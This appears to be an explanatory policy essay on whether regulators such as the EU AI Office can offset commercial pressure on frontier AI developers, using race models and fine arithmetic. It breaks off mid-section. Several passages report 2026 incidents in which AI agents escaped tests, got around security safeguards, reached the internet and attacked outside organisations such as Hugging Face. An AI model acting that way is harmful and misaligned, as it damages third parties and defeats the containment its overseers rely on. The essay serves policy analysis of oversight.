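# Can Regulators Offset Commercial Pressure in AI Development, and What Capacity Would They Need?

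## Frontier AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies sell access to their models and compete to release better ones first. They also decide, mostly on their own, how much care to take in developing them. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to monitor those decisions. A long-running debate in AI policy is whether such a body can act as a counterweight, meaning that it shifts a developer's costs and gains enough to change decisions the developer would otherwise make for profit alone. The answer depends partly on regulatory capacity, which is the staff, skills, money, access and legal powers a regulator has.

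Few companies count as frontier AI developers. In September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Apart from Nvidia, these companies make up most of the American frontier developers. China has several more, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the total depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count.

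Lawmakers need a precise threshold for frontier AI, and they usually base it on computing power or money. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

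The decisions at issue start well before a launch. A developer decides how long to test a new model, how much of it outsiders may see, and how to use it inside the company, sometimes long before any customer sees it. It also decides how much to spend on security, both to prevent theft and to keep the model inside the systems built to contain it. The developer then chooses what to release and to whom, and a release can be limited. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, as The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

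A company's internal use of its AI models can harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, as the Greek outlet Newsit reported in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

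In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. A bar that plays loud music until two in the morning sells more drinks, but its neighbours lose sleep, and that loss doesn't appear in the bar's accounts. Hugging Face was in the same position as the neighbours because it had no say in how OpenAI ran its test but had to deal with the intrusion.

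Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what the regulator knows. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, described this problem to journalists in Lisbon in November 2026. She said the companies had filed the incident reports required by law, yet the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report can only reveal what someone in the company has already noticed, so someone has to test the systems to find the rest.

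### Who can compel whom

News coverage often fails to distinguish between the different kinds of organisations that check AI companies. Asking who can compel whom to do what helps distinguish them.

A regulator is a public body that can set or enforce binding duties on companies and impose consequences for breaches. An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, with or without legal powers, so one body can be both a regulator and an evaluator. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes technical specifications but cannot compel anyone to follow them. They gain force only when a law or contract refers to them, and even then the force may be slight. According to the CalMatters summary in *SB 813* (2026), SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it approaches incorporating national and international standards,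 which is a much weaker duty than meeting them.

A private auditor can refuse to sign off on a client's practices, but its right to see anything comes from its contract with the client, unless a law grants it access. Some legislators want government to license private organisations to check developers against safety requirements. These licensed verifiers are known in US bills as independent verification organisations.

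Legal power and practical access do not always go together. By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel developers, had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model and still had no access, The Decoder reported. The comparison slightly favors the British arrangement, because the Commission could not yet enforce its powers over such models. Still, it shows that an evaluator with a good working relationship can gain access before a regulator does, although the evaluator has no recourse if a developer refuses.

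### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The enforcement powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

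*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and for any further information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can also examine the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can demand access through the software interfaces that customers use or by other technical means, including source code.

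The extent of this access became clear only in July 2026, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try and prepare for it.

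*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

These three articles use the word "request" throughout, but providers can be fined for ignoring one. Under Article 101, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu in *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the fine for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request for information, access or corrective measures can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

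A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to launch a model, so the office has to notice a problem and then act on it. The European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence points to an infringement. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's recent postponement of the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. By late 2026, the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information over the summer's incidents.

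### Britain, the United States and China

The British government set up its institute in 2023 to monitor risks and chose not to regulate frontier development. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote that the new government that took office in 2024 had promised to regulate it but had not done so by July 2025. They proposed a flexible regulator, working from broad principles, for the most advanced development. The institute remains an evaluator and relies on agreements with developers for access.

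The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It too tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Because it belongs to a standards agency, it combines two of the roles described above, neither of which carries a power to compel.

In the United States, binding duties on AI developers have come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the CBS News article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents promptly from 1 January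 2027. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject.

California has since added a second layer with SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations. The Secretary of State chaptered the bill, the last formal step in making it law, on 9 September 2026, as chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters and LegiScan both record this in *CA SB813* (2026), though some accounts wrongly say the bill failed in the 2026 session. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the verifiers. From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registration. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year.

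California now regulates AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that neither law requires a developer to hire one, though an audit may help a company defend itself against a liability claim. The same executive order raises the possibility of going further and having verifiers work on site at frontier companies.

China regulates AI services when they are offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content. The 2023 measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not apply to an accident during internal testing.

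| Body or law | What it can compel | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and information (Article 91); access for evaluations (Article 92); compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93); fines (Article 101) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers grant access by agreement | Evaluator without statutory powers |
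| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; developers grant access by agreement | Evaluator inside the federal standards agency |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors; no duty on developers to have an audit | Signed 9 September 2026; duties phase in |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
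| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and algorithm filing for certain public services; content labels | In force |

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier developers. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those margins fall short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, and President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final bill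 should contain, and no agreement on whether federal rules should displace state rules (preemption).

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, are already divided over how far it should preempt state law. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would also bar states from adding their own substantive requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026); Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. The change would matter greatly to California and New York,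 because it would leave them free to demand more of developers than the federal law does.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. On a plain reading, this excludes a model in its first months on sale. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, while that breach began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill was still in committee in late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not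 pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

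## How profit and competition affect safety decisions

Commercial pressure is the net profit that a developer expects to lose by taking more care over a model. Part of this is delayed or forgone revenue, a loss that even a company with no competitors would face. Another part is business that rivals win during the delay. Extra testing may also prevent accidents that harm outsiders, but the developer would not have paid for all of that harm, so preventing it adds little to the developer's profit.

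In a hypothetical case, suppose six more weeks of testing would cost a developer $300 million in sales and a further $500 million in business lost to a rival, but save it $200 million in expected accident costs. Testing would lose the developer $600 million overall, so it releases the model now. Without a rival, testing would still lose it $100 million, so it would still release. The testing would also spare outsiders $700 million in expected harm. Because the rival's $500 million is mostly a transfer between companies, testing would cost society about $300 million and save it $900 million. An agreement among developers to slow down together would not be enough in this case, because it would remove the fear of falling behind but each developer would still gain $100 million by releasing early.

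Keeping a finished model off the market is expensive for Anthropic, because its customers mostly pay by use while many of its infrastructure costs stay the same whatever it sells. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, another AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December. It warned investors that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit's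 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Anthropic can bear some of the expense of a delay, since thezvi also counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half.

The fear of falling behind depends on how close the rivals are. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay and called it "very substantial" because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

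It is less certain that being first is profitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI in 2019, describes the advantages of entering a market early and late. The first company to offer a product can lock in customers and secure scarce talent, data and hardware. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from how the market reacted, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction. They also note that in a race without a finish line, a leader far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed than one with rivals close behind.

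### A model of the race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model of a race between two developers to dominate one market. Each developer either follows safety precautions throughout or ignores them throughout. Precautions cost money and take time, so a developer that ignores them moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and if both finish together they split it. A developer that ignored precautions may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

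In one numerical example of an AI race, a careful developer needs 100 steps to finish and pays 1 unit per step for precautions. A careless developer pays nothing for precautions and moves 1.5 times as fast. The prize is 10,000 units. During the race, the market also yields 4 units per step, which the two developers divide in proportion to their speed.

The payoffs are averages per step. If both developers are careful, each gets half the prize (50 units per step) plus 2 units from the market, minus 1 for precautions, which makes 51. If only one is careful, it misses the prize and keeps 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 units. Its careless rival wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 units per step, and takes 2.4 more from the market. If both are careless, each gets 75 + 2 = 77. Multiplying the careless payoffs by the chance of avoiding a disaster gives these figures:

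| Payoff per step to a developer that is | Disaster risk 20% | Disaster risk 50% | Disaster risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful, with a careful rival | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| careful, with a careless rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| careless, with a careful rival | 121.9 | 76.2 | 15.2 |
| careless, with a careless rival | 61.6 | 38.5 | 7.7 |

At a disaster risk of 50%, a developer earns more by being careless whatever its rival does. It earns 76.2 instead of 51 if the rival is careful, and 38.5 instead of 0.6 if the rival is careless. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers end up with 38.5 when each would have earned 51 if both had been careful.

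When the risk of disaster is 20%, two careless developers earn 61.6 each, more than care would bring them, so each developer's interest no longer conflicts with the pair's. At 90%, care earns more on average than carelessness against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless (25.8 against 11.5), and developers in the model tend to copy whichever approach does better. Even then, a developer that is certain its rival is careless would earn more by being careless too (7.7 against 0.6), so safety still depends on some trust between them. A "disaster" in the model means only that a developer loses its own gains, so these percentages are not estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

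More generally, if a careless developer moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, the conflict arises when the disaster risk is between about 1 − 1/*s* and about 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 33% to 78% when *s* = 1.5. Two careless developers earn more than two careful ones when the risk is below this range, while care does better against a rival that might be careful or careless when the risk is above it. Han (2022) concludes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that only this range needs regulation, and that punishing all risk-taking would suppress useful innovation where the risk is low.

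Even a small gain in speed can create the conflict. If carelessness makes a developer only 10% faster, the range runs from 9% to 70%. Two developers who both rush save little time, but either can take the whole prize with a slight lead. These conditions would fit an industry whose top developers are months apart, provided that the leader does take most of the market.

That condition looks doubtful for AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for part of 2026, yet its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. In the model, a careful developer also gets no share of the prize when its careless rival suffers a disaster, but in a real market some of the rival's customers would switch to the careful developer. In both respects, the model overstates the reward for speed.

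Han and colleagues' model also understates the conflict because it includes only the developers' gains and losses. At a risk of 20%, two careless developers together earn 123.2 units per step and two careful ones earn 102. If carelessness also imposes more than 21.2 units of expected harm per step on other people, society would be better off with care, but both developers would still prefer speed, so they would have no reason to agree on precautions between themselves.

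Han and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would struggle to estimate the risk and speed of a new technology in advance. Without both estimates, nobody can say which range frontier AI falls in. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that how customers and regulators change the race is still an open research question.

### When the market rewards safety

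Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers, which together make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They argue that AI companies face the same incentives, but in a weaker form.

A company that aims only for profit will still invest in safety if dangerous products lose money. Customers can create that incentive on their own if four conditions hold. The company must know how safe its product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before they buy or by seeing what happens to others. They must care enough to pay more for safety or buy elsewhere. And the company must expect to need their business for long enough that its reputation matters.

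Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers cannot judge the safety of a large model, just as airline passengers cannot judge aviation software. Developers have trouble measuring it too, so an overconfident company may skip tests that it needs. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a bad way for customers to learn about irreversible harm.

Customers also have little reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that assesses defendants before trial. Its errors harm the defendants more than the buyer.

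Lawsuits can make a company pay for some harm to outsiders. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat stops growing once the damage is large enough to bankrupt it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, have so many causes that a court could hardly hold one company responsible. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects the claim that liability alone would make AI safe, though he wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care.

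Anthropic treats reputational damage, lawsuits and regulation as business risks. It acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. These disclosures are weak evidence that such fears change decisions, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News.

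The warning about other companies' incidents also suggests a weakness in relying on reputation to restrain developers. If one developer's accident damages the reputation of all, the careless developer bears only part of the loss, and careful developers may share the rest. Each developer then has less reason to spend on its own safety and more reason to want rules that bind the others.

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

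This claim comes from an interested party and has no figures to support it, though the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. It probably works best for practices that rivals can copy with little loss. Publishing safety research may do a company little harm, but copying a rival's six-week delay may cause it to fall behind. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is real, and that a leading company that pulls others towards better practice also speeds up the field. In thezvi's view, this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

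### What developers say about slowing down alone

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies asked for a mechanism to pace development in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting "embedded evaluators", who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Shared safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would have to wait for cooperation, first among companies in democratic countries and eventually among governments.

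Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust rules, so Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between them or to permit such talks within narrow limits. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces the risk that customers misuse it, but it doesn't protect outsiders from being harmed during internal tests, as Hugging Face was.

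Developers have given evaluators some access, but thezvi reports that they have not provided the full access they promised, partly out of a commercial interest in protecting their intellectual property.

Han and colleagues propose a stricter kind of promise. Developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment, and only signatories who break it are punished, so developers who don't sign can still take risks. In their simulations, this reduced unsafe behaviour where the model has a conflict and did not suppress risk-taking where the risk was low. Altman made his promise in a post on X, which gives Anthropic no way to punish OpenAI for breaking it.

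Comparing what Anthropic does alone with what it asks of everyone gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter. Since November, the company has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If safety requires 60 days, Anthropic's rule falls well short, and the obvious explanation is fear of falling behind. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may grow. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest gains of its Gemini model.

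Developers have a reason to exaggerate competitive pressure, because they can use it as an excuse for not trying to slow down on their own. Tech Trenches says that in June Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this a promise the company would never have to keep. But Anthropic also described this pressure to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, writing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research, the same activity Amodei wants to slow.

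### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026, at least once before any major public accident. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, so the July attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted that decision. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

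In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify as a response to accidents. The company moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In September, however, he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons he had changed his mind about the pace of development, and had mentioned similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. No accident with this model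 forced the company to stop, but the policy behind the delay followed accidents that summer.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, which delayed some launches. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. For a company in a close race, moving those staff off capability work may matter as much as the six weeks.

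It is difficult to check how much the delay set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see pretraining begin. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic little.

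Outsiders cannot easily tell what motivated these decisions. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos out of conviction, or because it feared the blame and regulation that would follow if someone misused the model. Askell and colleagues expected companies to have both kinds of motive. To study a worst case, they assumed that companies cared only about profit, but they said they did not find this assumption plausible. The Mythos decision supports their view, since a developer in a pure race would not give up part of its lead unless forced to.

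The examples come from only two companies, though, and Anthropic had an unusually large cash reserve. A developer with less money, or one trying to catch up, would find the same delay harder to afford. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume training. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line thezvi quotes with approval.

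## The argument that a regulator can offset commercial pressure

The argument that a regulator can act as a counterweight has five premises:

1. Profit alone leads developers to take less care than would be best for society.
2. A regulator can change a developer's costs and gains enough to alter its decisions.
3. The regulator will want to use its powers.
4. It can learn enough about the developer's models to use those powers well.
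5. Companies do not cancel the effect by moving development or sales abroad.

If one of these premises fails completely, a regulator can offset little of the pressure, even if the others hold. For example, a regulator that understands every model but never acts does not change a developer's calculations. In practice, each premise probably holds to some extent, so a regulator may offset part of the pressure but not all of it.

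The evidence on profit and competition supports the first premise, though nobody has measured how much safety the market fails to provide. Simple models help assess the next two premises, that a regulator can make carelessness unprofitable and that it has a reason to do so.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if breaking it would cost more than it gains. The cost is uncertain, because the regulator may not notice the breach or may decide not to act. The company therefore complies when:

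*chance of being caught and punished × penalty > gain from the breach*

In the earlier hypothetical case, six more weeks of testing left a developer $600 million worse off. If a law required that testing and the regulator punished half the developers who skipped it, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make skipping it less profitable, on average, than doing it.

The same condition gives a rough test of the EU's fines. Suppose a developer has revenue of $70 billion a year, about four times the $17 billion that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a full year at that level. OpenAI told investors in September that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд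 за квартал* (2026). The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

For this developer, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is $2.1 billion. If the developer can launch a new model a month early by skipping a legally required safety step, and the model adds 20% to that month's revenue, it gains about $1.17 billion. That is 56% of the maximum fine, so even that fine deters the developer only if it expects to be punished more than 56% of the time.

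Now suppose the regulator also suspends the developer from the EU market for three months, and that this market provides 20% of its revenue. The suspension costs $3.5 billion in sales. The total penalty rises to $5.6 billion, and the required chance of punishment falls to 21%.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If half the extra revenue went on computing and other costs, the gain would be only $0.58 billion, and the fine alone would deter at a 28% chance of punishment. If the Commission imposed only half the maximum fine, the penalty would be smaller than the original gain and would not deter even if it were certain. An early launch might also win customers who stay for years. If that were worth a full month's revenue, or $5.8 billion, the fine and suspension together would still be too small to deter.

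The legal definition of turnover creates a further problem when companies grow quickly. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the cap on turnover "in the preceding financial year", but the gain from an early launch depends on current sales. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). If the Commission fined OpenAI in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $390 million. That is less than four days' revenue, based on the company's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. It is also about 1% of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

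| Case | Gain from launching a month early | Largest penalty | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $70 billion, 3% fine | $1.17 billion | $2.1 billion | 56% |
| Same company, 7% fine | $1.17 billion | $4.9 billion | 24% |
| Same company, 3% fine and three-month suspension | $1.17 billion | $5.6 billion | 21% |
| OpenAI at its third-quarter rate, 3% fine on 2025 revenue | $0.67 billion | $0.39 billion | No chance is high enough |
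| OpenAI, same fine and three-month suspension | $0.67 billion | $2.39 billion | 28% |

On these assumptions, a 3% fine cannot deter any company whose current revenue is more than 1.8 times last year's. OpenAI's was about three times last year's. The cap will rise relative to current revenue if growth slows, and a fine in 2027 could be based on the larger revenue of 2026.

A higher cap on fines would also help. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the AI Act already allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, such as selling systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A 7% fine alone would do nearly as much as the 3% fine and the suspension together. The 7% cap does not apply to a provider that neglects its safety duties for a general-purpose model.

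### Power over release

A suspension costs a company its current sales, so the penalty grows as the company does. It also gives rivals time to win the company's customers, which turns competitive pressure into a reason to comply.

A regulator can deter early launches more easily if it can stop them before they happen, because the developer then never receives the gain. In the $70 billion example, a developer caught after the launch pays $2.1 billion but keeps the $1.17 billion it earned by going early. If the regulator stopped the launch in time and also imposed the fine, the developer would pay the $2.1 billion without earning the $1.17 billion. The chance of punishment needed to deter an early launch would fall from 56% to 36%, with no increase in the fine.

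Stopping a release can also prevent harm that no later payment could repair. The European Commission must prove fault before imposing a fine, but it can ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn without doing so.

The example assumes a severe suspension, in which the developer loses all its EU sales for three months. But a restriction under the AI Act applies to a particular model. If the developer could keep selling its previous model in Europe, it might lose only the extra 20% that the new one brings in. The suspension would then cost $0.7 billion instead of $3.5 billion, and the chance of punishment needed would be 42%.

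A suspension also hurts the customers who rely on the model, including hospitals, banks and government departments. Developers know that a regulator may hesitate to impose one for that reason. A large penalty that a regulator seldom uses may deter less than a moderate one that it uses routinely. Control over sales also gives a regulator little influence over a model that a company is still testing or using internally. The regulator would need a power over internal use, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

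### The chance of punishment so far

The European Commission has a short enforcement record. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Newsit, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents could begin in December or January.

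It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

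Before a developer pays a fine, the regulator has to discover the breach, show that the law covers it, decide to impose a penalty and win any appeal. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of punishment would be only 41%. That is below the 56% needed in the $70 billion example but above the 21% needed with a suspension. The 80% is illustrative, and nobody can yet estimate the real figures from a few months of enforcement.

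Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of this chance, so early cases also influence other developers by showing them what to expect.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

The calculation so far treats a developer as a single company dealing with a regulator. But many AI products pass through at least two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

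The two companies are a generalist and a domain specialist. The regulator first announces its minimum safety levels. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the generalist develops the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level further. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more, and each additional improvement costs more than the one before.

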